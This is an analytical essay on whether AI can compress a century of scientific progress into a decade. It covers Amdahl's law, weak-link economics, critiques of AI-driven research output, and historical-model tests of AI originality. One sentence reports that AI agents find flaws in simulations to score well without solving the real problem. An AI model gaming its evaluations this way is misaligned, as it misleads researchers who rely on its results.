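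The same calculation makes it harder to see how Amodei can be open to 1,000 years of progress in ten years. A chain ten times as long would also leave 23 days per step. His position is consistent only if most of the extra progress comes from many separate lines of research, and no single line advances by anything like 1,000 years.

AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments. In the protein work, Claude's designs succeeded at about twice the typical rate, so each round of testing should yield about twice as many usable proteins. But The Next Web points out that the laboratory tests still take weeks.

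Trials in patients take much longer. Amodei argues that very effective drugs need less testing, and allows about a year for each. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, and adds that AI needs rich data from early human studies before it can design such drugs.

### Whether AI would stop at the level of top humans

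Other critics think the forecast is too cautious. Amodei mostly describes a large population of AI systems somewhat better than the best humans, but nothing obviously stops AI from becoming far more capable than that during the same 5 to 10 years. Such systems might put more thought into overcoming a single bottleneck than civilisation has ever put into any problem. They might also build robots that run experiments much faster than people can. If so, a tenfold speed-up could be far too low an estimate.

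Amodei replies in a footnote that AI probably will help to create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. If a project depends on cells growing, a smarter system still has to wait for them. He similarly told Patel that models could keep getting smarter, but that this might matter less once they had "solved human biology".

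The first half of the footnote looks increasingly right. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. The second half is harder to assess, because nobody has observed the returns to intelligence far above the human range. It also seems to conflict with Amodei's expectation that intelligence will increasingly find ways around the other limits. If AI replaced most animal experiments with reliable simulations, extra intelligence would become more useful for a while. Amodei adds that his scenario is probably close to the fastest change society could absorb without extreme turbulence, which is a good reason to want a limit but doesn't show that one exists.

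### How the forecast has changed

Amodei later broadened the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that if the world deals with the risks of AI, it will probably get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". His reasoning about a few key discoveries was specific to biology, so it gives only limited support to a forecast about science and the economy as a whole.

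He has also paid more attention to what happens after a discovery. He told Patel that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio survives despite decades of vaccination. He also worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could process them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported that he was calling for reforms at agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration to speed up approval of AI-discovered drugs.

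Amodei's public forecasts have become less conditional. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), he wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, a period that starts immediately instead of when powerful AI arrives. He went further in November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade".

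EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the 2024 essay set different goals for the four conditions. For Alzheimer's the goal was prevention, since existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For heart disease it was better treatment, and for mental illness a cure in most cases. For cancer, Amodei thought that cases and deaths could each fall by 95 per cent or more. He was optimistic partly because cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by 87 per cent in a century and by 95 per cent in about 148 years, so the fall in deaths he thought possible would take more than a century of progress on the existing trend.

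The new deadline is also tighter than the old one. If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, the late end of Amodei's June estimate, his original forecast of 5 to 10 years would end between mid-2033 and mid-2038. The forecast he gave investors ends in November 2036.

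## The case that the slowest steps set the pace

Amodei expects a century of progress in biology to take ten years rather than one year because experiments have to be done one after another. Critics who cite the same delays doubt that even ten years would be enough. They can accept everything Amodei says about how capable AI will become, because their argument is about the steps that stay slow.

### Amdahl's law

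The arithmetic comes from computer design. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program could run on many processors if part of it had to run on one. The same reasoning applies to a research project that takes a year. Let *p* be the share of the year spent on work that AI can speed up, and suppose AI does that work *s* times as fast. It then takes *p*/*s* of a year, while everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up of the whole project is the old time divided by the new:

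speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, but 1 − *p* does not change, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). The cap is tenfold if AI can accelerate 90 per cent of the work, and fivefold if it can accelerate 80 per cent.

| Share of work accelerated | That work 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
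| 80% | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 95% | 6.9-fold | 16.8-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

With AI that works 100 times as fast as people, a tenfold speed-up requires *p* to be about 0.91. With AI that works only ten times as fast, *p* would have to be 1, which allows no slow steps. Both speeds fall within Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

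If the pace of research grows exponentially to fit a century of progress into a decade, it ends at about 37 times today's pace. By then, the steps that AI can't speed up must take less than 3 per cent of the time that research takes now.

The law applies to a single project whose steps happen in sequence. A laboratory that can't finish a drug any sooner might still use AI to work on ten drugs at once, and its field would advance faster. But this works only if there is enough of whatever the slow step uses, such as patients, instrument time or a senior scientist's attention.

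### Where a cap of ten comes from

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to Amodei's forecast. Liang breaks a task into small decisions and calls a decision novel if an AI agent can't predict what the person in charge would want. People have to make the novel decisions. A better agent reduces the effort they spend on each part of the task, but a task twice as long still takes them twice the effort. They also have to keep checking for mistakes, since an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

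Liang then supposes that about 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and 10 per cent is insight, where each idea depends on the results of the one before. That limits the speed-up to about tenfold, which would turn 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, as Amodei predicted.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Liang gives no data or citation for the 90/10 split. An 80/20 split would give 10 to 20 years, and a 95/5 split would give 2.5 to 5. The process also reaches the cap of ten only if routine work takes no time. Liang calls a tenfold speed-up of routine work plausible, but that would make the whole process only 5.3 times as fast, so a century of progress would take 19 years.

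The limit on the speedup also depends on which work is slow. Liang counts running assays and screening compounds as routine work that AI can accelerate, but leaves physical experiments out of the underlying model because AI can't hurry them. Amodei treats thinking as fast and experiments as slow. If both human insight and experiments cause delays, those delays add up. If human insight took 10 per cent of the time and waiting for experiments took another 20 per cent, AI could make research at most 3.3 times as fast.

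Liang concedes that an AI system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. A faster system can shorten a chain of ideas in a way that extra copies of a system can't. The tenfold cap therefore holds only as long as people supply the insight.

### Weak links

Economists make a more general version of the argument. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services, which improve more slowly, expand. Overall growth then depends more and more on the slow industries.

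Charles Jones, one of the three, calls the essential tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Better engines or computers would not have prevented the accident.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When it is zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Whenever it is below one, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one task still leaves total output finite.

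Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suppose that a third of national income pays for cognitive work and that AI becomes infinitely productive at all of it. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output rises by only 50 per cent. It rises by less than 20 per cent at 0.3, the value they prefer, and more than triples at 0.75. At 0.5, their formula for the gain is 1/(1 − share), which is Amdahl's cap with a share of income in place of a share of time.

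The history of computing is good evidence for a low elasticity. Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper.

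However, those computers improved at only a limited set of tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI that could make those decisions well would remove a weak link that faster computers left in place.

### What happens when money can move

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the weak-link model to research and finds that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. His main examples use an elasticity of 0.5, roughly the median across hundreds of scientific and technical fields in his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, though that study compared the people on research teams, not machines.

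In his model, a laboratory can also move its budget to the tasks AI has not taken over, which raises the cap. Suppose that 90 per cent of both its time and its spending goes to tasks that AI makes instant and free. Amdahl's law then caps the speed-up at tenfold. But the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, which used to get a tenth of it. If ten times the money buys ten times the output on those tasks, the cap rises from 10 to 100. A tenfold speed-up would then require AI to take over tasks that account for only about 68 per cent of spending.

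In Benjamin Jones's example, a third of research spending initially goes to machines and other non-labour costs. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would also have to take over about half of the tasks researchers now do. If it took over 90 per cent of them and was infinitely productive, progress could be up to 225 times as fast.

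The higher cap depends on what money can buy. A laboratory with ten times the budget can buy more microscopes and hire more technicians, but it can't shorten some waits however much it spends. The argument from weak links is strongest for those waits.

Benjamin Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", because slow fields can hold back the economy even if others advance quickly. This is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose century of progress is an average across all fields. Suppose half of all fields advance 19 times as fast as before and the other half don't speed up at all. The ordinary average speedup is tenfold. But if the economy needs the products of both halves and can't easily substitute between them, the right average is closer to the harmonic mean used in Amdahl's law, which is only 1.9.

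This argument has two good replies. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project AI's effects on 65 American industries and find that slow industries do little to reduce overall productivity gains if workers and capital can move freely between industries. Coey (2025) points out that broad sectors can change radically even while overall growth is sluggish. A century of progress in mathematics and materials would still be remarkable, even if it barely showed up in economic statistics.

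Weak links don't rule out very fast growth. When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 (*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026).

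### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory assumes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that someone can do at a computer. He argues that four other things would then limit science.

One limit is deciding which of a vast number of plausible ideas deserve attention. Another is physical access to specimens, instruments and facilities. Validation would also remain difficult, because someone has to work out which conclusions the evidence supports. The last is institutional choice, since an accountable person or body has to set priorities and accept risks.

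He illustrates them with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Researchers then have to check the measurements against calibration and processing records before calling either material a success. A project leader may also have to choose between the more informative candidate and the one needed for an urgent mission. Ten times as many proposals would not make room in the schedule for a third material.

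DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that selecting ideas and checking conclusions are largely reasoning, so making reasoning easier should make them easier too. He accepts this and concludes that the remaining limits come from things no amount of inference can supply, such as measurements nobody has made and the authority to run a dangerous experiment.

This makes physical access and institutional choice stronger candidates for lasting bottlenecks than the other two. But more thinking can also stop being productive for lack of new information, even before laboratory work begins. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which Pal and colleagues ran a hypothesis-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts and connections, but the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. At some stage, a new measurement would probably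 have been more useful than another round.

### How a bottleneck can move

Amdahl's law treats *p* as fixed, but *p* depends on how people organise the work. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argues that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest, while automating the remainder adds more. Peyman Shahidi, a doctoral candidate interviewed by MIT Sloan, similarly finds that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a threshold, beyond which reorganising work around it is worthwhile. Small early gains may therefore reflect old routines more than a permanent limit. Reorganisation can remove queues and hand-offs between teams, but it won't speed up biological processes such as cell division.

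Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose researchers have 1,000 possible explanations, and each round of experiments rules out half of those that remain. They need ten rounds to find the right one. If AI designs experiments that rule out nine-tenths each time, they need three. If the original ten rounds took up a tenth of a project's time, the cap on the project's speedup rises from 10 times to about 33, even though each experiment takes as long as before. This is a more precise form of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply that AI could put enormous effort into designing each experiment. It requires that experiments capable of ruling out so many explanations exist.

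Simulations can rule out candidates before anyone tests them. But *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that simulations are often crude approximations, and that AI agents are good at finding flaws that let them score well without solving the real problem. It recommends using simulations to filter ideas, not to replace experiments. Simulations used this way still need occasional new measurements to show where their predictions fail.

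Sometimes the slow step gets faster or cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of genome sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude since the first human genome. They contrast it with drug development, where the cost of each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation. At that rate the cost rises tenfold in 30 years. Advances in computational design and automated screening did not bring down the cost of the whole process, partly because clinical trials became more expensive.

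Human judgement could also become less of a bottleneck. Liang expects the share of work that is novel to shrink as AI systems gain experience, and says the assumption most likely to fail is that agents don't learn during a task. Suppose an agent needed help with its first decision, had a one-in-two chance of needing it with the second, a one-in-three chance with the third, and so on. On average, it would need help about 7.5 times in its first 1,000 decisions and only 9.8 times in its first 10,000, so human effort would hardly limit even very large projects.

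### Telling a fixed bottleneck from a movable one

It would be hard to tell from overall growth whether a bottleneck is permanent. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, two economies follow nearly the same growth path for 75 years, even though one will eventually automate everything and the other will always need people for some tasks.

The share of time that the slow step takes is also misleading. A project might need nine months of analysis and one month of experiments. If AI does the analysis 100 times as fast, it takes under three days, and experiments go from 10 per cent of the project's time to 92 per cent. If AI also halves the time needed for experiments, they still take up 85 per cent. Judged by share alone, the bottleneck gets worse in both cases, even though the project finishes almost twice as fast in the second case as in the first.

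A better measure is the total time the slow steps take per confirmed result, on problems of similar difficulty, as AI improves. If the experiments still take a month after several generations of AI, the overall speed-up will level off at tenfold. If their duration falls to two weeks and then to one, the limit on the speed-up is rising.

Researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from that of extra money, because a laboratory can also shorten its queues by buying more instruments. Benjamin Jones suggests experimentally varying the inputs to research tasks and measuring the effect on the results. For example, some teams could get better AI while others got more instrument time. If the first group ran as many experiments as before and each took as long, while the second group finished sooner, then AI could not yet relieve the bottleneck, though money could.

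## The case that more research output is not more progress

A laboratory could confirm ten times as many results a year without its field advancing ten times as fast, because the results might be minor or other scientists might never read them. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI is likely to widen this gap between output and progress, and might even slow science down. Both use AI enthusiastically in their own work. They expect the effect to vary between fields and think reforms could reverse it.

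### Evidence of a gap

The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Nobody can measure progress directly, so Kapoor and Narayanan rely on five indirect signs that progress has not kept up with output. One is the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, and the other four come from the papers and discoveries themselves.

Park and colleagues studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the studies it had drawn on, as though it had replaced them. Disruptive work became a smaller share of a growing total, while the number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant. Changing citation habits may explain part of the decline, and some critics blame an error in the data. AlphaFold also counts as not disruptive under this definition, so a decade full of equally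 useful tools might barely raise the measured rate of disruption.

Milojević counted the distinct phrases in the titles of papers, because new ideas tend to bring new terms. The count rose until the early 2000s, then levelled off and fell. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated later ones about as important as earlier ones. If breakthroughs had multiplied as fast as papers, the Nobel committees would have had far more to choose from, and the scientists should have rated later discoveries higher.

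Clancy found that the share of prizewinning work published in the previous 20 years fell from 90 per cent in 1970 to 50 per cent in 2015. That could mean recent breakthroughs are rarer, or that too many good discoveries are competing for a fixed number of prizes, which would lengthen the wait between publication and prize.

These studies make a good case that progress has not kept pace with the growth in papers, researchers and funding. They are much less clear about whether progress has slowed in absolute terms, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge.

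MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much the same history but explain it differently. In their equation, progress stays steady despite growing effort because discoveries get harder (*λ* = ¾, *β* = 2.4). Progress would also stay steady if extra effort achieved nothing (*λ* = 0) and discoveries got no harder (*β* = 0). Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that science runs out of easy discoveries, because better tools and new fields keep supplying more. Taken to its limit, their view would mean that extra effort slows progress (negative *λ*) and knowledge makes discovery easier (negative *β*). At a *λ* of −0.5, doubling the effort would slow progress by 29 per cent. We can't tell from the historical totals which explanation is right, so the argument depends on how extra research could do harm.

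### How extra papers could do harm

More papers can slow progress by using up researchers' attention. Chu and Evans analysed citations among 90 million papers and found that in large fields, a surge in new papers entrenches already famous ones. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each read 200 papers a year. If the field publishes 10,000 papers, each gets 20 readers on average. If AI helps the same researchers write 100,000, each gets two. An author with an unfamiliar idea then has little chance of reaching the people who might develop it.

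A century of progress in a decade would make this far worse. If the number of papers published each year keeps doubling every 12 years, the next century will produce about 5,600 times this year's total. Publishing that many in ten years would mean an average of 560 times this year's total every year. People could not read that much, so AI would have to do most of the reading, or each paper would have to contribute far more.

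Career incentives add to the problem because universities can easily count papers and grants, while real progress may take decades to recognise. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical researchers increasingly concentrate on molecules already considered important, although riskier experiments might teach them more. AI that makes papers easier to write also makes it easier for researchers to raise their paper counts without making more progress.

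The extra papers may also contain more mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan report that even before generative AI, machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tools. Other scientists often can't check such work. Researchers promised to share the data and code behind about 1,800 biomedical papers, but for 93 per cent of those papers they shared nothing. A faulty paper can mislead a field for years, whereas a company that sells faulty software loses customers.

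*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024), the best direct evidence on AI, compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, across six fields. According to *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, an essay on the study, scientists who used AI wrote many more papers, gained more citations and won promotion sooner, but AI-assisted research covered a narrower set of questions. The version published in *Nature* put the narrowing at about 5 per cent, which is small beside a roughly threefold difference in papers per scientist. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists in fashionable fields may have adopted AI first. The evidence so far suggests that progress grows less than output, but not that AI slows science down.

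### Prediction without understanding

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that AI could make a wrong theory more useful and so delay its replacement. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their orbits. The Sun-centred model was about equally accurate and replaced the Earth-centred one because it was simpler, so better predictions would not have led astronomers to it.

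A modern experiment had a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on ten million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits very well. When they tried to extract the law of gravity from it, they got a different wrong law for each planetary system, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The result shows that accurate prediction alone is not enough to yield the law. It does not rule out that a more general system could find the law, because this model had learned only from orbits.

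Solving a field's major problems can drive researchers away from it. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that colleagues advised students to avoid the subject. Thurston believed that interesting questions remained and that neighbouring fields suffered from the neglect. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could have this effect in many fields if it finds the answers that would have earned researchers credit, leaving them little reason to build up understanding.

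OpenAI has partly accepted the distinction between output and progress. In October 2026 it released AI-written manuscripts in mathematics, computer science and physics, and called them "a form of raw research data" (quoted in Manton Reece, *AI-assisted science*, 2026). It asked outside experts to organise groups that would turn the results into scientific understanding. If people have to understand every result, their reading time limits how much AI can speed up science, as Amdahl's law describes.

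How much human understanding matters depends on the purpose of the research. In pure mathematics, it is the main goal. A weather forecast is useful even if nobody understands the model behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan place most fields between these two. MacAskill and Moorhouse could count a new technology as progress even if only AI understood how it worked.

### What changed by November 2026

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan later set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the effects. They chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take its potential and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Their own position, the missing quadrant of the title, is high on both.

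This argument differs from the 2025 essay's, since institutions can delay the benefits of AI even if AI does no harm to science. It also leaves room for a large speed-up. The usual objection to predictions of rapid cures is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that they do, but go on to ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs in simulations and how regulators could change. On this view, whether medicine can make a century of progress in a decade depends partly on how fast institutions can reform.

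They cite Amodei's essay as an example of the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove bottlenecks. That isn't quite fair to Amodei, who lists five things that limit what intelligence can do and allows about a year for each drug trial. The disagreement is more about whether AI can find ways around slow institutions or people have to reform them first.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. So even in 2026, they had doubts about both what AI could do and how institutions would use it.

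### Answering questions and asking them

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, raises an objection that would apply even if scientists had unlimited time to read and AI made no mistakes. He argues that "an Einstein in a data center" would have to ask questions nobody else had thought of or dared to ask. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks current models are more like "yes-men on servers", which rarely challenge the assumptions they are given. He considers inventing the game of Go a harder feat than mastering it, which AI has done.

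Before plate tectonics, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. An AI system trained to give the answers experts then considered correct would have become very good at explaining mountains that way, and it would have been penalized for saying that continents move.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more technical version of the argument. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from a rule, induction is inferring a rule from many examples, and abduction is proposing a new explanation that doesn't follow from either the existing theory or the data. Einstein had very little data that called for general relativity, his theory of gravity, so Zahavy thinks he could not have reached it by induction. A language model might deduce the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions,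 but Zahavy considers it "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions.

One historical example isn't enough to support that conclusion. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planetary-orbit experiment, called the result a real conceptual advance. 张 reports his view that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas from the existing literature. Conceptual novelty may therefore be a matter of degree rather than a single jump that AI either can or can't make.

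Historical examples are also a poor test of models trained on accounts of that history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a fairly small model, with 20 billion parameters, could pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when the researchers named the episodes, but 48 per cent when they disguised the names, which is about what guessing would achieve. The exception was relativity, which the model always got right because a formula identified the theory. The experiment covered only five episodes and one model, but it suggests that some apparent scientific judgement is memory.

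### Rediscovering relativity

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed getting around the memory problem by training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it could reach general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that success "would be AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

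Several groups have trained models on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used writing from before 1900. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists 3.29 billion parameters. Hla described to the model experiments that physicists of 1900 could not explain, and gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. 张 reports that the model once suggested light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the facts.

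Nick Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). It can't be used for Hassabis's test because general relativity was well known by 1931, but the team wanted to see whether it could predict later discoveries. It sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, probably because the training data included newer text labeled with the wrong date.

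A third model has a more suitable cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens. They also wrote a benchmark of 2,344 historical events to check that the model's knowledge covered its own period and nothing later. They report reasonable language understanding, but no attempt at relativity.

These failures are weak evidence of what the best AI of 2026 could do. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 50 times as much text as talkie had. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a comparable model, and adding text written by a modern AI would introduce later knowledge. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Chronologic*. Models trained only on historical text were the best at recognising which answers suited a period,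 but commercial models were much better at writing such answers.

If the model did produce general relativity, that result would need careful interpretation too. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea behind the lift thought experiment and predicted that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The model would have these ideas to start from, but it would still have to connect them, which took Einstein four more years. If researchers had the model generate 10,000 theories and then picked out general relativity, they would have done the hardest part themselves, using what they already knew about physics. A fair test would make the model itself choose only a few theories to submit.

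AI could also fail the test and still bring a great deal of progress. Gene sequencing and better batteries did not require overturning physics. But the past century also included quantum mechanics and plate tectonics, and a system that could only work within existing theories would not have produced either.

### Whether better AI escapes the objections

A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Kapoor and Narayanan were discussing AI much like the language models of July 2025. The AI leaders they set out to answer were predicting the effects of very different future systems. This is a good reply to some of their points, because powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would write better code than most scientists do, find errors in published work and look for explanations as well as predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to help reproduce papers and catch mistakes.

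The reply is weaker against their points about institutions. A hiring committee that counts papers will keep rewarding quantity however good the AI is. Errors that enter the literature before powerful AI arrives could also mislead the AI systems that learn from that literature.

In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), the economist and blogger Noah Smith argues that AI removes some of the causes of the slowdown, starting with the limited supply of talent. He cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 per cent. The number of AI researchers could grow without any such decline, and they could work on many questions at once, even if they were poor at collaborating on a single one.

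Smith also argues that AI can ease the "burden of knowledge". Human scientists need decades of training to reach the frontier of a field, and by then they may have fewer original ideas. AI can read the literature quickly and show people where the frontier is. In an earlier post, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he wrote that one AI system can be an expert in every subject at once. No person can, and specialists who work together still have to explain their ideas to one another.

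This answers the attention argument better than the argument from sheer numbers does. If AI can read all 100,000 papers in a field, an unfamiliar idea no longer depends on two human readers. But someone or something still has to recognise that the idea is good. An AI reader that shares the field's assumptions could overlook the same papers that people do, which is Wolf's worry again. Smith's examples from 2026, such as early drug candidates, don't settle this, and he himself calls them minor and preliminary.

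### What could change each side's mind

Hassabis has named the result that would persuade him. Wolf is nearly as clear, and would need to see AI pose a question that changed what a field worked on. Zahavy's claim is easier to refute, because it would take only one new theory that a language model formed from sparse evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan set no such threshold, and they reject the idea of one true measure of progress. Their argument does imply that it would be weakened if a field used AI heavily and its researchers then took up new concepts more often than before, because extra output would not have crowded out progress there. Expert reviewers accepting papers from AI agents would be an earlier sign, though acceptance alone would only show that AI can produce respectable papers.

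A large rise in AI research effort that produced little progress would be awkward for Smith, and for MacAskill and Moorhouse, if it happened in a field that doesn't have to wait for experiments. Mathematics is the obvious place to look. If AI settled thousands of open problems over several years and mathematicians found few ideas in the proofs worth using elsewhere, it would be hard to blame slow experiments for the lack of progress.

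Both sides could learn from a forward-looking version of Hassabis's test. Researchers could ask a current AI system for a short list of new hypotheses, publish the list with a date, and check some years later which hypotheses scientists had confirmed and built on. The system could not have read the answers, and it could use all of modern science. Human experts could submit lists of the same length for comparison.

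## How a century of progress could be measured

A dated list of hypotheses could show whether an AI system has good ideas. To judge whether a field had made a century of progress in ten years, someone would also have to estimate how much progress a century normally brings. Economists have several ways to measure this, as do bibliometricians, who study science through its papers and citations. Different measures can lead to different conclusions about whether the field had made a century of progress.

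### Productivity statistics

Total factor productivity (TFP) is an index of real output divided by an index of combined labour and capital inputs. It rises when businesses produce more with the same workers and machines. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the output of American businesses outside farming grew 2.6 per cent in 2025 and their inputs grew 1.7 per cent. TFP grew 0.8 per cent, which differs slightly from the gap between those two figures because of rounding.

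Total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.0 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025. A century at that rate would multiply it by 2.7, and achieving the same gain in a decade would take growth of 10.5 per cent a year. But TFP grew only 0.6 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, and using that rate as the baseline lowers the target by about 40 per cent, to 6.2 per cent a year. Growth is still far below either target, and output per hour worked, a simpler measure, rose 2.2 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

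TFP is also a poor guide to technology in any single year. It captures all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, including gains in efficiency and shifts of resources between businesses. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series, puts TFP growth at 3.9 per cent in 2021 and −1.1 per cent in 2022. That swing reflected an uneven recovery from the pandemic rather than a surge and then a decline in technology.

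Statisticians can also miss real progress, especially when nobody pays for it. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found little evidence that worsening mismeasurement of information technology explains the productivity slowdown after 2004. This is only mildly reassuring, because free mathematical proofs and longer lives could be harder to price than computers were.

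### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides the rate of progress by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A company that spends $20 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 has 200 effective researchers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That number grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind the growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

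| Case in Bloom and colleagues | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up about 1.7-fold |
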